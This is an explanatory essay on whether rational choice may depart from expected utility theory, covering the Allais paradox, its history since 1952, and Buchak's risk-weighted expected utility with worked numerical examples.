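# Can it be rational to weigh risk differently from expected utility theory?

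## What does expected utility theory require, and how do the Allais choices break it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when she does not know which outcome her choice will bring. She multiplies the value to her of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in the 1940s, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to choices where the probabilities are not given. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais first presented a pair of problems in which many sensible people choose in a way that no expected utility maximiser could. Some economists and philosophers have held ever since that the theory excludes reasonable attitudes to risk, and the philosopher Lara Buchak built a rival theory on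 that view in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Both camps agree that people make Allais's choices but disagree about whether those people are mistaken.

### The formula

Suppose that a lottery L pays outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ. Write u(x) for the utility of an outcome, a number for how much it is worth to the person choosing. The expected utility (EU) of the lottery is then

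EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has a convenient sample: a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. On average it pays $180. Now imagine someone for whom the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 units to her, $200 about 14.14 and $300 about 17.32. For her,

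EU(L) = (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 17.32) + (0.2 × 14.14) ≈ 13.02

A sure $180 gives her a utility of about 13.42, so she prefers it to the lottery, although the lottery also pays $180 on average. She would even swap the lottery for a sure $170, which gives her a utility of 13.04.

The square root was made up for the example. To find a real person's utilities, decision theorists look at which gambles she would accept. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, and she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4. This method assumes that she ranks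 lotteries by their expected utility, which is the point in dispute.

### Risk aversion as a curve

The woman with the square-root utilities is risk-averse about money. She prefers a sure sum to any gamble that pays the same sum on average, and more generally she dislikes any change that spreads a gamble's payoffs further apart without changing their average. An expected utility maximiser can have this attitude only if her utility function is concave, which means that it rises less and less steeply because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If she starts with $180, losing $80 would lower her utility by about 3.4 units, while gaining $80 would raise it by only about 2.7, so she would turn down an even bet between the two. If her utility function were a straight line, she would be indifferent to the bet, and if it grew steeper as her money increased, she would want to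 take it.

The Stanford entry on rivals to expected utility also uses two coffee drinkers to illustrate another reason people may dislike risk. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but she wants a very large upside before she gives up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. A curved utility function correctly explains the first drinker's preference, since a second cup is worth nothing to her. The second drinker has what Buchak and others call global sensitivity to risk, meaning that she cares about features of the gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome or its spread, as well as each individual outcome. Expected utility theory can represent her preference only with the same curve, which misrepresents how much she likes coffee.

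A defender can answer that utility was never meant to measure enjoyment. On this view u is any set of numbers that reproduces a person's choices, so a bent curve that reproduces them can't be wrong about her enjoyment. This answer holds as long as some curve fits, but even a curve that fits can have odd consequences, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose a person would refuse, at any level of wealth, a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large. Few people who turn down the small bet would go that far. Her refusal of the small bet implies that the next $110 are worth less to her than the last $100, so the value of a further dollar falls by at least an eleventh over a stretch of $210. Because she refuses at every level of wealth, these falls compound,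 until even an unlimited gain would add less utility than losing $1,000 would take away.

### The axioms and what they prove

Modern defenders of expected utility theory usually argue from four conditions on preferences rather than from the formula itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's successors refined these conditions, and each looks modest when taken alone. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the lottery she started with and less money.

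Continuity requires that, if she ranks three options from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. This means that however terrible an outcome is, she must accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for any improvement. Many people balk at this when the terrible outcome is death and the improvement is $10, though the entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

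The fourth condition is the independence axiom. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. Someone who prefers a theatre ticket to a concert ticket must also prefer a coin flip between the theatre and a dinner to a coin flip between the concert and that dinner. The chance of dinner is the same either way, so it should not affect the choice.

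The representation theorem shows that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not imply that she calculates expected utilities, or that u corresponds to a feeling. Anyone who ranks lotteries in some other way must therefore break at least one of the four conditions, and whoever defends her has to explain why that condition is not a requirement of rationality.

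Savage worked with acts instead of lotteries. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella, for example, is very comfortable if the day is dry and miserable if it rains. Savage derived both a person's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences among acts. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some event, those outcomes must not affect the choice between them. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates the principle with a three-horse race. One bet pays $100 if horse A wins, another pays $100 if horse B wins, and neither pays anything if C wins. Someone who prefers the bet on A should still prefer it if both bets also paid $100 when C wins.

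Independence and the sure-thing principle are so similar that Allais conflated them. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox* (2018), argues that they are not mathematically equivalent, whereas Pawitan and Lee treat them as equivalent when the probabilities are known. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Independence is a condition on mixtures of probabilities, while the sure-thing principle is a condition on events and does not involve probabilities. Deriving one from the other requires assuming that a person is indifferent between any two acts that give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Savage's axioms together imply this indifference, but the sure-thing principle alone does not.

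### The two problems

Allais stated his problems in francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million. Later writers usually put them in dollars. In the first problem a person chooses between

- A: $1 million for certain;
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second she chooses between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing;
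- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people make the Allais choices, taking A in the first problem and D in the second. In an early experiment by the psychologists Slovic and Tversky (1974), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) recounts, 17 of 29 subjects did so. The group was small, but other studies of the period found the same pattern. People usually explain that option A guarantees a fortune, and that the chance of a larger one doesn't seem worth a 1% risk of getting nothing. In the second problem, they reason that they will probably get nothing whichever option they choose, so they may as well give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times the size.

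Suppose now that she maximises expected utility. Since she prefers A to B,

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Subtract 0.89 u($1m) from both sides:

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Since she prefers D to C,

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

Subtract 0.89 u($0) from both sides:

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m)

The second result reverses the inequality in the first, so no utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million can satisfy both.

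If the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $5 million is 1, then A beats B exactly when the utility of $1 million is above 10/11, or about 0.91. C beats D under the same condition. A strongly concave utility function therefore explains why someone takes the sure million, but it also commits her to C. She can consistently choose A and C, or B and D, but not A and D. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) lists the Allais choices among the forms of risk aversion that concave utility cannot capture. They also weaken the defender's answer about the coffee drinker, because here no utility curve reproduces the choices.

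The algebra shows that the Allais choices conflict with expected utility theory as a whole, but not which axiom they violate. To identify the axiom, Mongin introduces an auxiliary lottery that gives the largest prize with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Option B amounts to an 11% chance of playing this lottery and an 89% chance of $1 million; option D amounts to an 11% chance of playing it and an 89% chance of nothing. Replacing the auxiliary lottery with $1 million turns B into A and D into C. By independence, her choice in both problems then depends on whether she prefers $1 million to the auxiliary lottery, so if she prefers A to B, she must also prefer C to D. The argument also assumes that a two-stage lottery is as good as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Someone who rejected that premise could keep independence and still choose A and D.

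With a hundred numbered tickets, one of which comes up at random, the conflict with the sure-thing principle is visible at once:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In each problem, the last column is the same for both options, so the principle requires her to ignore it. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D.

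Pawitan and Lee propose that the conflict lies with Savage's continuity axiom instead, because changing a single ticket turns a gamble into a certainty and reverses the preference. But the axiom requires only that the possibilities can be divided finely enough that a change on any one part doesn't reverse the preference. One ticket in a hundred may not be a small enough part, and Pawitan and Lee concede that their reading relies more on the axiom's intent than on its exact wording. The Allais choices violate the sure-thing principle as it is stated.

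### Describing, judging and advising

Whether the Allais choices refute expected utility theory depends on what the theory is for. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, separate three tasks. A descriptive theory describes how people do choose. A normative theory describes how a rational person would choose. Prescriptive advice helps real people who want to choose better but who get confused, feel regret and change their minds. Economists often use expected utility as a rough description of behaviour, and it fails as a description because the Allais choices are common and the theory excludes them. It could still be correct as a norm however many people make those choices, just as arithmetic is still correct when people make mistakes in addition.

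An experiment on medical decisions illustrates why the fact that people commonly make a choice does little to show that it is rational. Patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Bell and colleagues report that 61% preferred the treatment with no immediate deaths when they read the figures as deaths, but 37% did when they read the same figures as survivals. Most subjects who saw that they had been inconsistent wanted to revise an answer. Hardly anyone would build a theory of rationality to accommodate that pattern. Whether the Allais choices are errors of the same kind has been contested since a 1952 conference in Paris, where Allais and Savage argued about how a rational person would choose, not just how people typically do.

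Bell and colleagues imagine an adviser helping a patient choose between two treatments. In 78 of every 100 cases, the adviser can match the treatments so that they lead to the same result, and he invites her to set those cases aside. In the remaining 22, with a little rounding, she must choose between a gamble with equal chances of dying during treatment and living more than five years, and the certainty of living between one and five years. By the sure-thing principle, her answer is meant to settle the original choice. Simplifying the choice this way may help her think clearly, but it also introduces a certainty that neither treatment offered. A person who makes the Allais choices responds to that difference, so for her the simplified question may be a new one whose answer does not carry over to the original choice.

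### Three ways to respond

Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, sets out the options for a theorist who finds the Allais choices reasonable at first sight. One option is to call the choices errors. On this view, the axioms are like rules of logic, so a person who finds she has broken one should correct her preferences, though the axioms do not determine whether she should switch to B or to C.

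Another response is to keep the theory and redescribe the outcomes. A person who takes B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows she gave up a certain million, which is arguably worse than the nothing she would get from D. If plain nothing has a utility of 0, $5 million 1, $1 million 0.9, and nothing-with-regret −0.2, then A scores 0.9 against 0.899 for B, and D scores 0.1 against 0.099 for C, so choosing A and D no longer contradicts the theory. But redescription can make any pattern of choice fit the theory, and a theory that nobody can violate gives no guidance. The philosopher John Broome, who favours redescription, therefore wants limits on which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about. Redescription also creates a technical problem, because Savage's theory requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. These include an act that yields, for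 certain, nothing and regret at having passed up a certain million, and it is hard to say what such an act could be.

Buchak rejects both responses and concludes that the theory is too narrow. On her account, getting nothing is equally bad in B and D, and the explanation does not require regret. But getting nothing counts by a different amount towards the value of each gamble, because its weight depends on what else the gamble might have paid. To allow this, she replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition.

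## How has the judgement on the Allais choices changed since 1952?

Allais devised his two problems to argue about how a rational person ought to choose. By the early 1980s, most economists were using them instead as evidence of how people do choose. To refute expected utility theory as a norm, one must show that people who choose A and D are choosing well, not just that many people choose this way. Allais thought he could show this, but most of the economists who made his problems famous did not try.

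### The Paris conference

The leading decision theorists met in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Nearly all the Americans, led by Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, defended expected utility. The opposition consisted of three Frenchmen, Allais, Massé and Morlat, all trained as engineers.

Mongin went through the proceedings of the 1952 meeting and found that hardly anyone defended expected utility theory as a description of how people choose. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining real behaviour and defended only its "normative interest". Savage offered his axioms as principles that nobody would deliberately violate. Milton Friedman tried to steer the meeting towards empirical generalisations but got little response. Allais agreed that the question was whether a rational man should follow the theory, and told the meeting that "the problem lies here and nowhere else".

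Jallais, Pradier and Teira say in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* that Savage adopted the normative view only after Allais gave him a choice problem at a private lunch and his answer contradicted the theory. In a 1948 paper with Friedman, Savage had indeed defended the theory as a description of how people choose. But his conference paper already treats the axioms as rules of conduct, and in the recorded discussion Allais remarks that Savage freely concedes the theory does not apply to real men. Mongin's account therefore seems more accurate.

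Allais did not present his famous problems at the conference. He wrote them up that summer and published them in 1953. Morlat, however, did present a pair of his own:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, cautious | 1% | 49% | 50% chance of 2,000 francs |
| First problem, bold | 2% | 48% | 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs |
| Second problem, cautious | 49% | 1% | 50% chance of 2,000 francs |
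| Second problem, bold | 50% | none | 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs |

Many of the people Morlat asked were cautious in the first problem and bold in the second, where the two risks of death looked much the same to them. Moving 48 percentage points of probability from 1,000 francs to the guillotine in both options turns the first problem into the second, so independence requires the same choice in both problems. None of the options offers a certain outcome.

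Samuelson defended independence by supposing that a person prefers one lottery to another, and that a coin will decide whether she plays the lottery she picks or receives some third prize. If she receives the third prize, her pick made no difference. If she doesn't, she plays the lottery she picked, so she should pick the one she prefers. Allais replied that Samuelson was reasoning from the position after the coin has landed. Before it lands, she is choosing a whole set of chances, and the third prize may combine better with one lottery than with the other.

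### What Allais argued

Mongin reconstructs a four-step argument from Allais's 1953 article. Allais begins from the agreed point that expected utility theory does not describe how real people choose. He then argues that no set of axioms can settle how a rational person chooses, since one can always ask whether rationality requires the axioms.

His third step is an "abstract definition" of rationality with three conditions. A rational person ranks her options in a consistent order, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects what economists now call first-order stochastic dominance. This last condition means that she prefers one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some level. These conditions don't settle the choice between A and B, because neither dominates. A gives a 100% chance of at least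 $1 million and no chance of $5 million, while B gives 99% and 10%. The same is true of C and D, so the definition permits all four combinations of choices, including the two that expected utility forbids.

It also permits a person to care about dispersion, the spread of a gamble's possible values around their average. Allais thought it "improper to brand a cautious man irrational" for accepting a lower average in return for less dispersion. But someone who disliked dispersion enough would refuse a free lottery ticket, because a small chance of a prize increases the dispersion along with the average, and dominance rules out that refusal.

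Allais's opponents could answer that a short list of conditions begs the question as much as a long one. Mongin conjectures that Allais anticipated this objection and added his fourth step to answer it. That step is the "experimental definition" of rationality, under which we observe the choices of people whom we have other grounds for thinking rational. Allais had in mind prudent people of high scientific achievement who knew probability theory well. If they choose A and D, Allais's opponents must show that they are irrational.

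Jallais and colleagues trace the appeal to wise practitioners back to the eighteenth century. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli supported an early form of expected utility by pointing to how merchants insured their cargoes, and in 1784 Condorcet objected that sensible merchants look first at the probability of losing everything. Allais reasoned similarly in 1953 when he advised the Algerian mining office to balance the average gain from exploration against the probability of ruin. But as Jallais and colleagues concede, one must already have a view of good judgement to identify the wise, and successful practitioners may only have been lucky.

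The experimental definition of rationality also supported Allais's position less than he wanted. Later in 1952 he sent a questionnaire to people he had selected for their good sense, many of them decision theorists, and kept about a hundred sets of answers. On the famous pair of problems, 46% violated expected utility, while more than half made choices consistent with it. If these people's choices define rationality, then rational people differ in whether their choices fit the theory.

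Allais gave two reasons for choosing A and D. The first was that a very prudent person takes the guaranteed million, but where nothing is guaranteed she no longer has that reason for caution and can choose the higher average payoff. The second was that chances complement one another. An 11% chance of $1 million completes a guarantee in A, where the other 89% also pays $1 million, but in C the other 89% pays nothing. Allais denied that the 11% chance must be worth the same in both.

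Mongin finds complementarity a less natural reason than certainty, because a person deliberating compares A with B, not A with C. But complementarity is more general and can explain Morlat's guillotine, which does not involve certainty. Allais relied mainly on certainty, and several of his later texts omit complementarity.

Another of the economist Jacob Marschak's arguments for expected utility was that people who follow it will almost certainly come out ahead over a long enough series of gambles. Allais answered that most risky decisions are isolated events. A person who will be offered a sure million only once in her life can't count on her gains and losses averaging out over many gambles.

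### From argument to evidence

Allais turned to other work and published his questionnaire results only in 1979, in a volume he edited with Ole Hagen. By then a few experimenters had tested his problems, and some had also asked their subjects to reflect on the competing reasons. Across five studies between 1968 and 1979, the share of subjects who violated expected utility ranged from 27% to 61%.

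The 61% figure comes from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which used smaller sums. Their subjects first chose between 2,400 shekels for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first problem 82% took the certain 2,400, and in the second 83% took the chance of 2,500. The same paper introduced prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and replace probabilities with decision weights. Kahneman and Tversky presented the theory as a description of how people choose and kept expected utility as the standard for how they should choose. Mongin dates the change in the paradox's meaning to this paper.

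The experiments still bear on Allais's reasons. MacCrimmon and Larsson, writing in the Allais and Hagen volume, found that violations continue when a suitable uncertain lottery replaces the sure prize, so a taste for certainty cannot be the whole explanation. Most violators also choose A and D, and few choose B and C, whereas careless slips would be expected to produce a more even split. The pattern is therefore systematic, but that does not make it reasonable, since patients and physicians also switched treatments systematically when outcomes were described as survivals instead of deaths.

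Economists now wanted a theory that fitted these data and was as easy to work with as expected utility theory. Machina supplied one in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982). Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from nothing to $1 million always adds the same amount, whatever else the lottery contains. Machina dropped linearity and required only that preferences be complete, transitive and smooth. Preferences are smooth if the value of a lottery has no jumps or kinks as its probabilities change.

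A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Similarly, a person with smooth preferences ranks small changes to any lottery F as an expected utility maximiser would. Machina calls the utility function behind these rankings a local utility function, U(x; F). Expected utility theory is the special case in which this function is the same for every lottery.

The simplest departure from a linear rule, as Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, points out, is a quadratic one. Suppose that a person values a lottery at

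V = p₁R(x₁) + … + pₙR(xₙ) + ½w²

where w is her probability of winning anything at all, and R is 0 for nothing, 0.86 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million. A then scores 1.360 against 1.355 for B, and D scores 0.105 against 0.101 for C, so she makes the Allais choices. Her local utility is 0 for nothing and R(x) + w for either prize. Near A, where w is 1, a million has 1.86/2, or 0.93, of the utility of five million. That is above the 10/11 at which an expected utility maximiser would switch to the safer option. Near D, where w is 0.1, the figure is 0.96/1.10, or about 0.87, which is below it. She is more cautious when her prospects are good. Machina's general hypothesis was that people's local utility functions become more risk-averse in this way as their lotteries improve, and he used it to account for the Allais choices together with three other known kinds of violation.

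Many standard results still hold after the change. For example, a person dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged if and only if all her local utility functions are concave. Keeping such results was a large part of the theory's appeal to economists, but it has nothing to do with whether she is rational. Machina acknowledged that others had questioned the independence axiom as a norm, but he rejected it "as a descriptive hypothesis".

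Also in 1982, John Quiggin introduced rank-dependent theory, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on its place in the ranking from worst to best. Quiggin and Wakker (1994) later corrected its axioms in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*. Theories that only reweight each probability can favour a dominated lottery, and ranking the outcomes first avoids this. Quiggin's theory therefore meets all three of Allais's abstract conditions while allowing the Allais choices. Many economists used the formula to predict behaviour without endorsing it as a standard of rational choice. Starmer (2000) surveyed the field in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* and described it in the subtitle as a "hunt for a descriptive theory".

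### The normative question returns

Some writers kept discussing the older question. The philosopher Edward McClennen published "Sure-Thing Doubts" in 1983, and Sobel's *Machina and Raiffa on the independence axiom* appeared in a philosophy journal. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) returned to the dispute between Allais and Savage and suggested focusing instead on whether rational preferences must be transitive and whether only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter in comparing two acts.

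In 1989 Machina turned to the question of whether people ought to satisfy independence. Defenders of expected utility had argued that people who violate it cannot choose sensibly over time, and he replied that not all the planning principles behind this argument were sound. In a 1990 book McClennen defended carrying out a plan because one has adopted it. Buchak's 2013 book offered a rank-dependent formula like Quiggin's as an account of rational choice.

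In *Le paradoxe d'Allais*, Mongin (2014) argued that economists had lost something since 1952. He held that a person's choices are informative only if she is prepared to endorse them on reflection. In a later article, he reads Allais as concerned with whether the person is rational, as well as whether her choices are. On this reading, a rational person tries to make her choices follow general rules that she is prepared to defend, and does not abandon them when challenged.

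Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weak one is that a rational person may sometimes depart from expected utility theory. The strong one is that a rational person must sometimes depart from it, so some choices that fit the theory would be irrational.

Allais's appeals to certainty and complementarity support only the weak conclusion. Mongin compares a concern for certainty to the curvature of a utility function, which economists treat as neither rational nor irrational because consistency requires no particular curvature. A defender of expected utility will object that this comparison assumes independence is not a requirement of consistency, when in fact it is. The objection seems partly right, because Allais's reasons make A and D intelligible, but showing that they are permissible also requires an argument against independence.

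The strong conclusion depends on the person's own rules. Suppose her rule is to take a guaranteed fortune whenever she can get one, and otherwise to take the option with the higher average payoff. This rule requires A and D. If she took B and D instead, her choices would be consistent with expected utility theory, but she would have broken her own rule. Mongin adds that the rule must require the Allais choices, not merely allow them.

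Savage would fail the same test if he stood by A and D, since he endorsed the sure-thing principle. Following a rule one accepts also can't be enough to make a choice rational, because someone might sincerely adopt a rule that favours dominated lotteries. There must be some limit on which rules a rational person can hold, and a defender of expected utility will want that limit to include independence. We can fault her for departing from a rule that violates independence only if she was entitled to hold that rule, so the strong conclusion depends on the weak one. Buchak claims only the weak conclusion. On her theory, expected utility maximisers are also rational, because they are people who happen to weight each chance by its probability.

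## How does risk-weighted expected utility work?

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) keeps the utilities and probabilities of expected utility theory and adds a function that represents how much a person cares about the better and worse outcomes of a gamble. To see where this function fits, it helps to first write expected utility as a series of improvements on the worst outcome.

### Expected utility as a sum of improvements

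Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, imagines someone choosing between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The start-up could turn out in four ways:

| Result | Utility | Probability | Chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Great success | 6 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Amazing success | 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

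The stable job has a utility of 4 for certain. It pays the bills in return for long and boring hours, and so does a moderately successful start-up. By the usual formula,

EU(start-up) = (0.20 × 1) + (0.50 × 4) + (0.29 × 6) + (0.01 × 7) = 4.01

An expected utility maximiser therefore joins the start-up, though only just.

The last column of the table leads to the same total. Whatever happens, she gets a utility of at least 1. She has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 units more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of one more. So

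EU(start-up) = 1 + (0.80 × 3) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.01 × 1) = 4.01

### The risk function

In the second sum, each improvement counts in exact proportion to the chance of getting it. Buchak thinks a rational person may give it more or less weight than that. Her theory replaces each chance p with r(p), where r is the person's risk function. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

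REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r maps each probability p to a number between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as p rises. An impossible benefit therefore counts for nothing and a guaranteed one counts in full, so a gamble is never worth less than its worst outcome or more than its best. Because r never falls, raising the chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak's book also requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing. Raising the chance of a good outcome then always makes the gamble better, which is the dominance condition that Allais accepted.

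If r is convex, it gets steeper as p increases, so halving the chance of a benefit cuts its weight by more than half. Buchak calls a person with such a function risk-avoidant, and the usual example is r(p) = p². If r is concave, halving the chance cuts the weight by less than half, and the person is risk-inclined. An example is r(p) = √p. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

For the person with r(p) = p²,

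REU(start-up) = 1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) ≈ 3.10

She takes the stable job, which is still worth 4. For the person with r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth about 4.88, so he joins it. They agree about how good each result would be and how likely it is.

We can also find the weight of each outcome by subtracting neighbouring values of r. Failure has a probability of 0.20, but the risk-avoidant person gives it a weight of 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. She gives great success a weight of only 0.09, although its probability is 0.29. The risk-inclined person gives failure a weight of about 0.11, and he gives amazing success a weight of 0.10, although its probability is 0.01. If someone gave all the weight to the worst outcome, she would follow the maximin rule, which ranks options by their minimum alone. But then r would be 0 until p reached 1, and she would see no value in a free lottery ticket.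 Easwaran avoids this result by letting the weights grow towards infinity near the worst outcome, so that the minimum takes priority but every other improvement still counts.

A curved r allows for risk aversion without a curved utility function, which is what the second coffee drinker needed. In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed considers someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A coin flip between winning $1 and losing $1 is worth −1 + (0.25 × 2), or −$0.50, to her, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Reducing the loss by 67 cents or increasing the prize by $2 would make her willing to flip the coin. A cent off the loss is therefore worth more to her than a cent added to the prize, whereas an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would value the two equally.

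### The Allais choices

Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Then Allais's four options have these values:

- A: 1
- B: r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- C: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121
- D: r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

She takes A and D. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take B and D, because B would be worth 1.09 against 1 for A, and D would be worth 0.20 against 0.11 for C. The risk function changes only her first choice. Reducing the chance of at least $1 million from 100% to 99% lowers its weight by 0.0199, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021.

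Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, derives a general condition for the Allais choices:

r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99)

Under expected utility both sides equal 0.01, so the condition fails. The condition requires only that one percentage point of probability count for more next to certainty than around 10%. Buchak concludes that r must be convex, but a function that is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones can also satisfy the condition.

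Whether she makes the Allais choices also depends on her utilities. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and r(p) = p², she makes them only when the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. If she valued every dollar equally, $5 million would have a utility of 5 and B would be worth 1.0201, so she would choose B over the sure $1 million. This risk function therefore explains the Allais choices only if extra money adds less utility the more she has.

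### Rabin's calibration theorem

Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) gives another reason to look beyond the utility curve. It shows that, under expected utility theory, caution about modest bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose a person turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, though she may accept it when she is richer. In one of Rabin's examples, which Buchak repeats, she must then turn down a flip between losing $4,000 and winning $635,670 when she has $340,000.

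REU doesn't have this consequence if the caution comes from r. Starting from a fixed sum, a person who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² accepts a coin flip whenever the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. She refuses to risk $100 to win $105, but she will risk $4,000 to win anything above $12,000.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, questions how much Rabin's theorem proves about a single person. Utilities represent her preferences at one time, so the premise has to be that she would now judge the small bet unattractive for someone in her position with much more money. Armendt says he might turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 now but would take it if he had another $100,000, in which case the premise is false of him. The theorem is a bigger problem for an economist who uses one utility curve for a whole population over many years.

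It is also unclear how far the theorem favours REU. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, prove that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general non-expected-utility theories. REU's explanation of the small refusal depends on the person having a fixed sum to compare the bet with. Suppose instead that her wealth is already uncertain, with eleven equally likely levels, each thousands of dollars from the next. Winning $110 or losing $100 then moves her only slightly from each level, and the two results get nearly the same weight. With r(p) = p² and equal value for every dollar, she narrowly accepts the bet. Most people's wealth is uncertain in roughly this way, so if they still refuse small favourable bets, r alone may not be the reason.

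### Quiggin, Yaari and other relatives

REU has the same formula as Quiggin's 1982 rank-dependent theory, but Buchak derives probabilities from the person's preferences, whereas Quiggin took them as given. In the economist Menahem Yaari's 1987 "dual theory", utility is the amount of money, so r has to account for all of a person's caution.

Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed in the late 1980s, also adds up weighted improvements from the worst outcome. But it assigns weights to events without first giving them probabilities. The weights of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the weight of the event that one or the other occurs. REU is the special case in which each weight is a function r of the event's probability. Buchak objects that the more general theory uses a single number to represent both how likely the person thinks an event is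 and how much she lets it count.

Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's revision of their earlier theory, applies rank-dependent weights separately to gains and to losses from a reference point. Buchak points out in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that REU does not treat gains and losses differently. It therefore cannot describe some common behaviour. Armendt notes that people tend to prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $490. If every dollar is worth the same, the first preference requires r(0.5) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51.

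Buchak can reply that her theory is about rational choice, and that the same outcome can look like a gain or a loss depending on how someone describes it. Armendt agrees that reversing a choice because of a new description is irrational. But he thinks it may be reasonable to care about the difference between gaining and losing, since a strategy for pursuing one's aims needs a starting point.

### The case for a risk function

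Quiggin already had the formula, so Buchak's main contribution is her argument that a rational person may use it. She treats decision theory as an account of how to take suitable means to one's ends. To choose well, a person has to decide how much they value each outcome and how likely each option is to produce it. Buchak argues that these judgments aren't enough to choose between a guarantee of something fairly good and a chance of something much better, and that the person must also decide how much risk of a worse outcome to accept for a chance of a better one.

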